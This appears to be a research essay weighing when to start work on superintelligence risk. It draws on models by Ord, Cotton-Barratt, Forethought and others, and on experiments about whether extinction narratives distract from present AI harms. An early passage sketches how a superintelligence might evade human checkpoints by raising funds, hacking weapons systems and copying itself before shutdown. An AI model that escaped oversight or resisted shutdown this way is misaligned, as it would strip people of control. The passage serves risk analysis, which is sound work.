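Waiting is much safer if people will have later opportunities to intervene. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), argue that they will. AI depends on people to mine metals, run power stations, make chips and lay cables, so a superintelligence that understood this would want to keep humanity alive. It could do without people only if the whole economy were automated, and every major step in that direction would give people a chance to stop. Governments would likewise have to decide to build weapons of mass destruction that AI could control. Richards and colleagues say these steps would warn people when the risk deserved higher priority. They think planning much further ahead is impractical because the unknowns multiply.

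Swoboda and colleagues state this argument as a set of premises and test it. Before a superintelligence could threaten humanity, they write, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the economy, let it get access to dangerous weapons and lose the ability to switch it off. If people can intervene at each of these steps, they can prevent the catastrophe.

Swoboda and colleagues find the checkpoints that come after superintelligence unconvincing. A machine far better than people at planning and persuasion might make its own money on financial markets, hack into weapons systems without waiting for anyone to grant it access, and copy itself to other computers before people tried to switch it off. If the power grid depended heavily on it, switching it off could also cause widespread disruption. They don't show that such a machine would succeed, and these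 possibilities apply less well to an AI only slightly more capable than people. But anyone who plans to rely on these checkpoints needs a reason to think they would work.

Stopping before anyone builds a superintelligence is more promising, but people would have to recognise a dangerous system in time and agree not to build it. Swoboda and colleagues point out that AI models have gained abilities nobody predicted, and that methods for explaining how a model works can produce plausible but misleading accounts. A company can also pass a checkpoint without anyone being sure, as METR thinks Anthropic may have done with its early warning threshold for automated research. In 2023, an open letter asked AI companies to pause for six months, but none did.

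A checkpoint is useful only if someone has worked out what to look for, how to measure it and what to do next. So the argument is a reason to delay building some safeguards, but also to start assessing the risk early.

### Why preparation time matters

In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), Stuart Russell replies to Ng that the date of a problem doesn't settle when to start working on it. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, he argues, nobody would wait until 2068 to begin work, because nobody could say in advance how long a solution would take. He also thinks the comparison with Mars is misleading, because companies are spending heavily to make AI more capable, while nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars. He suggests comparing AI development to a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering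 what people would breathe there.

Richards and colleagues use asteroids to make the opposite point. An asteroid could wipe out humanity, they write, yet people spend little on preventing it because the chance is low and other problems are more pressing. Both examples are reasonable, but Russell's asteroid is known to be on its way, while Richards and colleagues have in mind one that nobody has found. The danger from AI is somewhere in between, since people can see that the technology is advancing but not whether it will escape their control. Astronomers search the sky for undiscovered asteroids, which costs far less than building a defence and shows whether anyone needs one.

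The same concern about preparation time applies even if Hanson is right that progress will be gradual. *Thoughts on Robin Hanson’s AI Impacts interview* (2019) points out that if advanced AI takes N years to build and making it safe takes N + 5, gradual progress still leaves people in a bad position. It describes a decade or two of worsening accidents in which the problem is clear but every proposed fix either fails or makes the AI less effective, so developers keep experimenting with the more powerful designs.

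This is a strong reply because it holds even if Hanson's main premise is true. It doesn't show that safety will take longer than capability, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how long either will take. It also lists questions that researchers could work on in 2019, such as how to make AI safe if developers build it with methods like those then in use. These questions partly answer Ng's complaint that there is nothing productive to do.

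### How Hanson's assumptions have held up

Hanson's prediction of gradual progress has been fairly accurate. No single system has suddenly overtaken all the others, and 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* (2026) describes AI as "gradually but relentlessly" becoming more useful every month for years, while opinion about it swung back and forth.

Hanson's estimate of how far off human-level AI was has held up badly. In 2019 he said he would be very surprised to hear anyone with broad experience of AI research say that it was almost here. By early 2026 many experts were predicting an imminent intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI. Even Ege Erdil's median forecast of 2040 is only about two decades after Hanson gave his estimate.

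Hanson's case for waiting depends on superintelligence being far off as well as on progress being gradual. He said in 2019 that it makes sense to build up a research field when the time this takes roughly matches the time until the field is needed, and that being wrong by a factor of ten would be crazy. If a field takes about a decade to build, most current forecasts put superintelligence close enough to justify starting now by his standard.

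AI that does AI research also complicates the idea of gradual progress. Each improvement may be small, but if each one shortens the wait for the next, many can fit into a single year. METR's November findings suggest this is already happening at Anthropic.

The warning Hanson proposed might come too late. He wanted to track official ratings of how automated each of about 800 American occupations is. He had found that over the previous twenty years, the factors that predicted automation barely changed, and automation had almost no effect on pay or the number of workers. National job figures still look fairly stable, but Anthropic estimates that Claude already leads about a quarter of the company's research and development. Hanson acknowledged that his data tracked AI's actual effects on jobs, not the small chance of an extreme outcome.

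In 2023 Hanson made another historical comparison, arguing that people in 1500 could have done little to work out how to control the organisations and weapons of the 20th century. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* (2023) accepts that today's knowledge of how to control AI is similarly poor, but objects that nobody in 1500 was a decade or two away from building something far more intelligent than any team of people, which might kill everyone if they failed to control it. Hanson answered in the comments that his critic kept assuming a single AI that had already outgrown all the others, and that this assumption couldn't explain why the AI's owners had failed to notice its early growth. This is a reasonable objection to stories of sudden takeover, but it doesn't justify the comparison with 1500, which depends on a gap of four centuries.

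Hanson's warning about crying wolf still has some force. *Thoughts on Robin Hanson's AI Impacts interview* replies that nearly everything its author had read on AI safety was careful to say that nobody knows the date. But such caveats can get lost, as when newspapers reported *AI 2027* as a firm prediction.

### Which work gains from an early start

In a 2014 analysis of when to work on existential risks, Toby Ord explained why someone might sensibly start one project now and put off another. He compared doing an hour of work early with doing it later, and found one consideration in favour of waiting and four in favour of working earlier.

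The one consideration in favour of waiting is nearsightedness. The further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take, how likely it is and what would help. Someone might spend ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer and then discover that the danger lay elsewhere, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Anyone designing ways to monitor AI in 2014, for example, could hardly have planned around people being able to read the reasoning AI models write out as they work. Ord now regards this as an extraordinary and unexpected safety advantage, according to Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours.

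Course setting means finding out whether an effort is heading in the right direction and changing it if not. It is worth more early, when more of the effort remains. Self-improvement covers training, better organisation and anything else that lastingly increases what people can do. It is also worth more early, just as a degree is more useful at the start of a career than at the end.

Growth increases how much work people can do later. Ord includes Hanson's point about investing money under growth, so saving counts as a useful early step. Recruiting can bring much higher returns than investing. Ord thought an hour spent early on building a movement could produce a hundred hours of later work, although a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse.

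Finally, some projects have serial depth, meaning each stage has to wait for the one before. No matter how many builders work on a skyscraper, they can't start the tenth floor until they have finished the ninth. Deep research may work the same way. Ord was least sure about this factor, because the business examples he knew of involved delays of a couple of years at most.

He guessed that specific research done in 2014 might have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, while work on growth or direction might be worth ten times as much. He then thought most of the danger from AI was 25 to 35 years away, because surveys of experts gave median dates of 2040 to 2050 for roughly human-level AI. A nearer date strengthens the case for specific research now, partly because growth has less time to compound. A movement that grew by 20% a year would be over 200 times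 as large after 30 years but only 2.5 times as large after five. Nearsightedness is also less of a problem now that researchers can experiment on AI agents that already do some AI research. Serial depth matters more, because the stages have to fit into fewer years.

Assessing a risk is a form of course setting. If a thorough assessment found that loss of control was very unlikely, funders could move money to present harms for the remaining years. If it found the opposite, slow work on safeguards could begin sooner. Either result is more valuable early, so an assessment can be worth doing when building a particular safeguard isn't. Ord made an exception for such work in 2014, saying that some specialist research might have to come early to establish whether a risk was credible.

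Hanson's small group, which would keep asking whether it is time to start, would be doing the same job. The disagreement is about how many people the job needs. A dozen would probably be too few today, since METR spent eleven weeks on a single company and was still unsure of its answer.

### The rising cost of changing course

Technologies also become harder to change once people depend on them, which is a reason against waiting that Ord's factors leave out. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described the resulting dilemma in 1980, in a passage quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018). He wrote that early on, when people can still control a technology, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it. By the time the consequences are clear, control has become "costly and slow".

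Genus and Stirling complain that researchers often cite Collingridge's dilemma but engage much less with his recommendations for dealing with it. He recommended keeping several technical options open, choosing technologies whose mistakes people can correct, and preventing any one technology from becoming too entrenched. A system of many small units leaves more choices than a few huge ones that need specialised and expensive infrastructure. These measures don't require an accurate forecast, so they suffer less from nearsightedness than a safeguard designed for one particular danger.

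The readable reasoning that Ord values is an example of how this could apply to AI. He thinks research that made models meaningfully more capable but their reasoning unreadable could be among the most harmful ever conducted. Companies can preserve readable reasoning fairly easily while their best models still have it. If every competitor had switched to a faster form of reasoning that nobody could read, any company that went back would be at a disadvantage. *Thoughts on Robin Hanson’s AI Impacts interview* makes a similar point about whole lines of research. The world could probably agree to abandon a dangerous approach that was decades from working, but it would have little hope of doing so once anyone could download the finished code.

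Collingridge assumed that the harmful consequences would eventually become clear. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review essay, argues that the tension between knowledge and control is more fundamental than in his version, which emphasizes the order of events more than uncertainty. With AI, people could come to depend heavily on one generation of systems and still not know whether the next would be safe. Waiting would then have made control harder without providing the knowledge that was supposed to justify the delay.

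### Questions to leave for later

Some people who expect AI to transform the world soon also recommend a kind of waiting. In 2026 researchers at Forethought argued that AI will eventually do far more and better research on how to handle AI than people can do now, and that people should therefore concentrate on the decisions they must make before that help arrives. The researchers define this early period as ending shortly after the capacity for such research reaches 100 times its present level. Their rough guess is that the period will last five years, though it might last anywhere from 18 months to 15 years.

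They would postpone most detailed work on aligning a superintelligence, on laws for living alongside superintelligent agents, and on how to share out distant galaxies. They would keep working on what could go wrong before superintelligence, including whether early AI researchers will produce real findings or overwhelm people with convincing nonsense. They also think it is worth asking which problems will arise early, and taking a brief first look at the postponed ones in case the expected help never comes.

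Ord agreed that this should affect what people work on but thought it was a weaker reason than it seemed. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI will later do over 100 times as much work on a question as people could do now, and a 50% chance that it will add nothing. Work on the question today is then worth about half of what it would be if no help were coming. If the chance of help is 90%, today's work is worth about a tenth. Half the value can still justify the work if the question is important and the person is unusually well suited to it. Ord also found it hard to be more than 90% sure of such help, because AI might become good at engineering well before philosophy, and outside researchers might not have access to the best systems.

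The Forethought researchers replied that for some questions they could easily be more than 90% sure. They may be right about work that consists mostly of thinking. AI can do much less to speed up treaty negotiations between governments or to help a new institution earn people's trust sooner. People who postpone the problem of controlling AI until AI can help must first be able to trust that AI.

### A worked example

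A simple calculation shows how much later work would have to improve to make up for the risk of being late. Let F(t) be the chance that dangerous AI has arrived within t years. A safeguard is ready in time with probability

1 − F(start + lead time).

In Ord's forecast, transformative AI has about a 20% chance of arriving within five years and about a 50% chance of arriving within 12. If a safeguard takes five years to prepare, it has an 80% chance of being ready in time if work begins now, and a 50% chance if work begins in seven years. Waiting is therefore better only if it makes the work more than 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6 times as effective.

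The table adds two other cases, assuming that the probability of arrival rises evenly between the fifth year and the twelfth.

| Work begins | Lead time | Ready in time | Improvement needed to justify waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 5 years | 80% | – |
| In 2 years | 5 years | 71% | 1.1 times |
| In 7 years | 5 years | 50% | 1.6 times |
| In 7 years | 2 years | 63% | 1.3 times |

The last row covers the case where AI has by then cut the lead time from five years to two. Waiting is easier to justify in that case but still needs justification, because superintelligence might arrive before the work has started.

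Hanson's savings wouldn't usually be enough by themselves. Money would have to grow by about 7% a year after inflation to pay for 1.6 times as much work in seven years. Ord assumed that ordinary investments double in two or three decades, so in seven years they would pay for only about 1.2 or 1.3 times as much.

Better knowledge could easily justify waiting. Ord guessed in 2014 that early research was worth less than a tenth of later research, and if that were still true, waiting would clearly be better. But he was writing about a danger decades away, and nobody has measured how much safety research would gain from a seven-year wait starting today. The required improvement, a factor of 1.6, is small enough that waiting may well be right for a technical safeguard whose design depends on what future AI looks like. For training researchers or setting up an inspectorate, the benefit of seven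 more years of knowledge would probably be smaller than the loss from delay.

The calculation treats a late safeguard as worthless, which understates its value if people could still use it to limit the damage. It also assumes that knowledge improves at the same rate whether or not anyone has started. This makes waiting look better than it is, because people discover some problems only when they try to build something. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord applies similar reasoning to slow projects such as writing a book. A book with a one-in-five chance of appearing too late still keeps 80% of its expected value.

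The results change a great deal if AI arrives in 2027, as the AI Futures Project's forecasts suggest it might. Suppose it is certain to arrive that year and equally likely to arrive in any month. A safeguard that takes five years would come too late whenever people started it. One that takes three months would be ready in 75% of cases if work began on 1 January and in 25% if it began on 1 July, so a six-month delay would have to make the work three times as effective to be worthwhile. New university courses and most new laws would be useless. The only useful measures would be those that people could finish in a few months or that delayed the arrival itself.

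Few people are that certain about 2027. Suppose there is a 50% chance of arrival that year, and Ord's figures roughly hold otherwise. The five-year safeguard would then be ready in about 40% of cases if work began now and 25% if it began in seven years. Waiting would still have to make the work 1.6 times as effective, because the safeguard would be too late for a 2027 arrival whenever work began. The possibility of very early arrival is therefore a reason to prefer quick projects to slow ones, but not to delay the slow ones.

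## Dividing effort between early and late arrival

People who start preparing now have to choose which arrival date to prepare for. Work that would help if dangerous AI came in 2029 often differs from work that would help in 2045, and many forecasters think the later date is more likely. An unlikely early arrival can still deserve more effort than its probability suggests, because people will have done less work by then and an extra researcher will make more difference than one who joins thousands of others after twenty years of research.

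### How the value of extra work falls

Cotton-Barratt (2015) modelled this idea in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*. The model assumes we don't know how hard the problem is. Suppose a safety problem might take 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 researcher-years to solve, and all four are equally likely. Ten researcher-years then give a 25% chance of success, 100 give 50% and 1,000 give 75%. Each tenfold increase adds 25 percentage points, but going from 10 to 100 takes 90 more researcher-years, while going from 100 to 1,000 takes 900.

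If the possible difficulties form a smooth range instead of four steps, the chance of success rises with the logarithm of the total work, x:

chance of success = a + c ln x

One more unit of work therefore adds c/x, so an extra researcher-year is worth ten times as much on a problem that will get 100 researcher-years in total as on one that will get 1,000.

Cotton-Barratt compared two problems. S is making AI safe if it reaches roughly human level within 20 years of 2015, and L is making it safe if that takes 20 to 70 years. The value of extra work on either is the probability that the problem turns out to be the real one, multiplied by how much the work raises the chance of solving it. Dividing one value by the other gives

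v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S).

Here p is the probability of each arrival period. The term n is how relevant today's work will still be when the AI arrives, and it usually favours the early problem because of nearsightedness. The term r is the total useful work each problem will have received by the time anyone needs the answer. Its ratio is inverted, with the late problem in the numerator, because each unit of work counts for less when the total is larger. The constant c cancels as long as people are about equally unsure how hard the two problems are.

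He collected estimates of these ratios from researchers at his institute. Eight people estimated the probability ratio after a discussion, and five estimated each of the other ratios without a discussion.

| Ratio | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, p(S)/p(L) | 0.22 | 0.17–1.7 |
| Relevance of today's work, n(S)/n(L) | 1.5 | 0.5–3 |
| Total work by arrival, r(L)/r(S) | 10 | 1.4–30 |
| Work already done by 2015, h(L)/h(S) | 3 | 1–10 |

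With the median values, the formula gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or about 3.3. So extra work on early arrival was worth about three times as much as extra work on late arrival, although early arrival was less than a quarter as likely.

### When work attracts more work

That calculation assumes that work done today has no effect on how much work others do later. Cotton-Barratt doubted this, so he built a second model in which effort on each problem grows exponentially and any added work grows at the same rate. If someone raises the total work done so far on a problem by 1%, the total stays 1% higher from then on. With logarithmic returns, that 1% adds the same amount to the chance of success no matter when the AI arrives.

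The late problem loses its disadvantage, because the crowd of future researchers is now partly the result of today's effort. All that matters besides probability is how much work each problem has already had, h, since one more unit is a larger percentage of a small total. The ratio becomes

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S),

which is 0.22 × 3, or about 0.66. Work on late arrival comes out about one and a half times as valuable.

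Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to be somewhere between the two models. He concluded that neither kind of work is several orders of magnitude more valuable than the other, and that work on late arrival should aim to attract more people, since that is its main use. He also leaned weakly towards more work on early arrival, partly because people avoid work that could make them look silly. Someone who gives early arrival a 1% chance and prepares for it for twenty years will very probably appear to have wasted the effort, even if it was a good bet.

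The estimates behind the medians vary widely. The first model gives 0.12 with the lowest figure in every range and 153 with the highest. Those extremes overstate the spread unless the same people gave the lowest or highest figures each time, but Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that swapping one colleague's estimates for another's could reverse the conclusion. The probability ratio is also out of date. Cotton-Barratt's early period runs to 2035, and Ord's broad forecast of March 2026 implies roughly a 40% chance of transformative AI by then. That makes the ratio about two-thirds, three times the median that Cotton-Barratt's colleagues gave.

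### Which input decides the answer

If we update the first model with Ord's 20% chance of arrival within five years and count the other 80% as late, the ratio of early to late probability is 0.25. If today's work is still 1.5 times as relevant to early arrival, the result depends on how much more work the late problem will get.

| Total work on late arrival compared with early | Value of early work compared with late |
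|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.75 |
| 2.7 times | 1 |
| 10 times | 3.75 |

Growth in the field can easily move the figure across the break-even point. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) puts past growth in the effective altruism movement, which has supplied much of the money and staff for AI safety, at 10% to 25% a year. If the total work done grew at those rates and late arrival came ten years after early arrival, the late problem would get between 2.6 and 9.3 times as much work as the early one. Early work would then be worth about the same as late work at 10% growth, and 3.5 times as much at 25%.

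Funding may soon grow faster than that. Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, which were worth $112 billion at the price of the company's November flotation, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). Pollard cites a rough projection of $37 billion or more a year in new giving from AI wealth, for causes ranging from global health to animal welfare. If a tenth of that went to AI safety, the total after two years would exceed the roughly $7 billion that Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker funded mostly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, has directed since 2014. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so little of their money would help if superintelligence arrived that year.

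This makes early work look more valuable, but the later funding is far from certain. The technology news site TNW points out that funding for independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on what those companies are worth. If superintelligence is late because progress has stalled, AI companies' shares will probably have fallen too, and work on late arrival might get much less funding than projected.

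### When early arrival looks hopeless

These results also depend heavily on the logarithm. If the value of an extra unit were inversely proportional to the square root of the total, rather than to the total itself, a tenfold difference in resources would change that value by a factor of only about 3.2. Cotton-Barratt's median estimates would then give 1.04, almost a tie.

Logarithmic returns also imply that a little work always has some chance of success. That may be wrong if a safeguard is useless until most of it is in place. A 2022 spending model for AI safety funders instead used an S-shaped curve, in which the earliest work adds little, the middle adds a lot and the last part adds little again. In the model, a single funder could spend money on research, spend it on influence over AI developers, or invest it for later. The goal was to find the schedule with the best chance of success.

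For a problem of medium difficulty, the best schedule in the model was to spend about 30% of the funder's capital a year during the 2020s if the median arrival date was 2030, 12% if it was 2040 and 10% if it was 2050. Funders were then spending at most 3%. Even when AI was likely to arrive soon, saving was better if no amount of spending could do much about an almost hopeless early arrival, but a few decades of preparation could reach the point where further spending sharply raised the chance of success. The money then did more good in the less likely case that AI arrived late.

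The model had about 40 inputs, many of them guesses, so its percentages are mainly of historical interest. One input, the movement's total wealth, was out of date almost at once. The model put it at $32.3 billion, including $17 billion that belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Anyone who had planned to save that money in case superintelligence arrived late would have lost it.

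How dangerous someone thinks AI is can therefore change which date they should prepare for. Delaney argues in *What timelines to act on* that someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely should expect most of the danger to come from unusually early arrival, when people are least ready, and should prepare for that. If they think catastrophe is very likely, they should expect people to survive only if AI arrives late, and they might do more good by improving the chances in that case. On balance, Delaney leans towards acting on the 30th percentile of one's forecast, the date by which AI has a 30% chance of arriving. In Ord's forecast, that date is about seven years away, compared with twelve for the median.

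### What preventing a takeover would be worth

Cotton-Barratt's model treats success as equally valuable whenever it happens. Forethought's note, by Mia Taylor and the philosopher William MacAskill, drops that assumption. They compare three dates for the full automation of AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. For each date they separate the risk that AI takes over from the value of the future if it doesn't. The benefit of work against takeover is then

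reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without takeover.

The benefit of work on everything else, such as preventing a coup by people who control powerful AI, is

improvement in that future × chance of avoiding takeover.

Work to prevent takeover loses much of its value if the future would go badly anyway, as does work to improve the future in other ways if takeover is likely.

Taylor and MacAskill each estimated the chances of clearing each of four further hurdles, assuming no takeover. Multiplying the four gives the chance of what they call a near-best future, and they use that chance as the value of a future without takeover.

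| Hurdle (Taylor / MacAskill) | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people don't end up controlling almost everything | 76% / 80% | 80% / 87% | 75% / 80% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a great war | 97% / 99% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 96% |
| Enough people with good enough values have power | 57% / 16% | 65% / 20% | 55% / 14% |
| People reflect well and strike fair bargains | 50% / 35% | 55% / 42% | 40% / 40% |
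| All four | 21% / 4.4% | 27% / 6.8% | 16% / 4.2% |

(The note gives 14% for Taylor's 2045 total, but her four estimates multiply to 16%.)

On these figures, the future is worth 30–50% more if AI research is automated in 2035 than in 2027. By 2035 governments would have had longer to prepare, and progress after automation would probably be slower, which would make it harder for a small group to seize power. The value is lower for 2045 than for 2035, mainly because Taylor and MacAskill think China would be more likely to lead by then, and that extreme concentration of power would be more likely if it did. Leaving aside how likely each date is, preparing for 2027 rather than 2035 is justified only if a person can reduce takeover risk by 30–50% more in the 2027 scenario.

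That is a modest requirement compared with the other uncertainties. Dividing the 3.75 from the earlier example by 1.5 still leaves early work ahead, at 2.5. Taylor and MacAskill also trust the general point more than the numbers, and admit that the same exercise on another day could easily have put 2027 first. The adjustment also depends on values. Someone who mainly wants to prevent people alive today from being killed could ignore most of the last two hurdles, and therefore most of the difference between the dates.

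### Whether later arrival is safer overall

Taylor and MacAskill expect takeover itself to be less likely if AI arrives later, because more people will have worked on preventing it and institutions will have had more warning. The one serious reason they see to doubt this is that current models pick up a good understanding of human values by learning from human writing, and a different kind of AI in 2045 might lack that understanding.

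If early arrival is more dangerous than late arrival, its share of the total risk is larger than its probability. Suppose early arrival has a 20% chance of happening, and the chance of losing control is 30% after early arrival and 10% after late arrival. Early arrival then contributes 6 percentage points of risk and late arrival 8, so early arrival accounts for about 43% of the total.

Later arrival also leaves more time for other disasters. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) separates state risks from step risks. State risks, such as nuclear war and asteroids, build up for as long as the world stays vulnerable. Step risks come with a single event, such as the creation of the first superintelligence. If its creation goes well, the superintelligence might remove many other risks.

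McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that researchers would need about 50 years to reduce that risk to nearly zero. Each year of delay would then cut the risk by about one percentage point. Using Ord's estimates of the risks from nature, nuclear war and environmental damage, he calculated that a year's delay would add only 0.003 percentage points of state risk, roughly 1/300 of the reduction.

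Other new technologies complicate the comparison, above all engineered pandemics. McAleese puts the combined risk from these technologies this century at about 8%, close to Ord's 10% for AI, and says that if it were higher or rising, faster AI development might reduce the total risk. Spread evenly over a century, 8% is 0.08 percentage points a year, so on his figures delay would still be safer unless safety research were about twelve times less productive than he guessed. But the yearly risk may not be constant. Taylor and MacAskill suggest that early AI could raise the risk of an engineered pandemic before anyone has a superintelligence to help prevent one. McAleese also warns that if computers keep getting cheaper during a delay, more groups will eventually be able to build a superintelligence, including some with no safety staff.

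The answer, like Bostrom's waiting times, depends mostly on how fast safety research reduces the risk, and McAleese had to guess that rate. His figure also assumes that people spend the extra years on that research.

### Who should prepare for which date

The best date to prepare for also depends on what someone has to offer. Forethought advises researchers and policymakers who already know the field, and could start at once, to concentrate on early arrival, because there would be no time to train replacements for them. It advises funders to focus on a date closer to 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. If progress is slower, funders may also have a period when they can pay for large numbers of human-level AI researchers that remain under control. The note tentatively recommends 2045 for people working on the future beyond takeover.

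*Timelines to what?*, a 2026 post on Coefficient Giving's blog, applies similar reasoning to one person's career. In its example, someone is considering a two-year master's degree in public policy starting in January 2027. The degree would make each later year of their work 40% more useful until the end of 2036. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033, the two options are equally useful, because five years of work with the degree, each worth 1.4 ordinary years, equal seven years without it.

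The post then replaces the single date with Ryan Greenblatt's rough view of when the most important decisions about AI will happen: 15% before 2029, 25% in 2029–32, 20% in 2033–36 and 40% later. Going straight to work covers the first three periods, for a score of 60. Taking the degree misses the first period but multiplies the next two by 1.4, for a score of 63. But if work before 2029 has three times the leverage of work in 2029–36, going straight to work scores 90, well above the degree's 63.

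The post says its leverage weights might be totally wrong, because they come from a survey that asked a slightly different question. Even so, the degree is the worse choice as long as work before 2029 has more than 1.2 times the leverage of work in the following eight years. A degree that doubled the person's usefulness would break even at a weight of three.

In the comments on Ord's *Broad Timelines*, one reader accepted that forecasts should be broad but still thought most people should concentrate on early arrival, partly because work aimed at early arrival transfers fairly well if AI comes late, while work aimed at late arrival seems to transfer less well in practice. If engineers build a monitoring tool for next year's models, both the tool and the engineers may still be useful in 2040. A plan to recruit today's schoolchildren would not help if AI arrived in 2028.

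Cotton-Barratt's ratio leaves out this transfer. If each unit of early work also produces a share t of the value of a unit of ordinary late work, the ratio rises by t. In the less favourable example above, a t of 0.25 raises the ratio from 0.75 to 1. Even fairly weak transfer would therefore make early work the better choice, provided that late work did nothing to help with early arrival.

That proviso is open to question. Nesov argues in *Short Timelines don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that people could hand unfinished research to the first AIs capable of continuing it. A critic replied that a short deadline still makes such research about ten times less useful.

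Preparing for early arrival can also do harm. Another reader of Ord's essay objected that AI companies use the possibility of early arrival to justify building more capable systems themselves, so that safer developers reach the frontier first. If this makes superintelligence arrive sooner, everyone else has less time to prepare. The transfer argument is much stronger for monitoring tools and trained staff than for building more capable systems.

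### Comparing this work with help for displaced workers

These models all compare different kinds of work on advanced AI, so they can't be used to decide whether an extra million dollars should go to AI safety or to people who have lost their jobs. Cotton-Barratt chose this scope because nobody has a good way to weigh a lower risk of extinction against what he calls "more normal-looking goods".

His formula can't simply be extended to cover both. The constant c, which measures how much a given proportional increase in work raises the chance of success, cancels when the two problems are similar, but a comparison with help for workers would require an estimate of it, and nobody has measured it. Logarithmic returns also fit a problem of unknown difficulty better than they fit financial support, since the ten-thousandth worker to receive a payment benefits about as much as the first.

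A proper comparison would begin with a common unit, such as years of healthy life. Suppose $1 billion gives 50,000 displaced workers $20,000 each, and each gains the equivalent of one healthy year. If everyone now alive were killed and lost an average of 40 years, the total loss would be about 320 billion years of life. By that measure, $1 billion of safety work would do as much good if it lowered the chance of extinction by about one in six million.

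Nobody could tell an effect this small from no effect, or from slight harm if the work helped companies release more capable models sooner, so safety work is not the clear choice that such a low threshold makes it seem. By contrast, researchers can check whether payments kept families housed or helped people return to work. The comparison therefore needs a defensible estimate of what extra safety work achieves, including the chance that it does harm.

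The comparison also needs an estimate of what would happen without the money. If a government would have supported the workers anyway, a donor's payment adds less than it seems to, and the same is true of safety research that an AI company would have funded itself. If AI eventually displaces far more workers than it has so far, money saved until then might help more people, but it would come too late for those losing their homes now. People would also still have to decide whether a tiny change in everyone's risk can outweigh a large and certain benefit to a few, because estimates of leverage can't settle that question.

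## Whether attention to superintelligence takes attention from present harms

Some critics think that concern about superintelligence does damage even when it costs no money, because it leaves people with less attention for the harms AI already causes. If this distraction claim is true, starting work early on preventing loss of control has a downside that calculations about lead times and leverage leave out. It would fall on the people AI harms today, and it would last longer if superintelligence came late.

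### How critics make the case

*Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, the June 2023 Nature editorial that Price answers, argues that the prospect of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to compete for it, which attracts investment to technology companies and weakens the case for regulating them. The editorial also says this prospect lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. Kate Crawford made a similar complaint in 2016.

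Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) set out the position of AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decisions, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. They take long-term risks seriously and accept that work on present and future harms could, in theory, inform each other. They think this fails once people multiply a small chance of extinction by the number of people who might ever live, because the result outweighs any present harm. This is a good objection to strong longtermism, but it is weaker against people who fear superintelligence because it could harm those now alive.

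In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) argues that the people building AI benefit from warning about it, because the warnings make them look like humanity's indispensable guardians. Meanwhile, he argues, the public stops discussing the software that dictates Amazon warehouse workers' movements.

"Obviously we should worry about the apocalypse," the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick told Mills (2026), in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, but he is also worried about "1,000 other things", including jobs. He wants governments to encourage companies to use AI to help workers instead of replacing them, and fears that nobody will discuss this if the panic focuses on extinction.

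These critics are making at least three separate claims:

- People who hear about extinction worry less about present harms.
- Governments, newsrooms and funders do less about present harms.
- AI companies escape scrutiny for harm they are already causing.

Any of these could be true without the others. Voters might care as much as ever about biased hiring while their legislature spends its session on superintelligence.

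### Whether people worry less

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about public worry in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about existential threats from AI. Another read about immediate harms, another about AI's benefits, and the last read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the style the same across groups. Depending on the study, participants then judged how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

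The table shows how reading headlines about existential threats changed the average rating. The last column gives the probability of a change at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of comparisons.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
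| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

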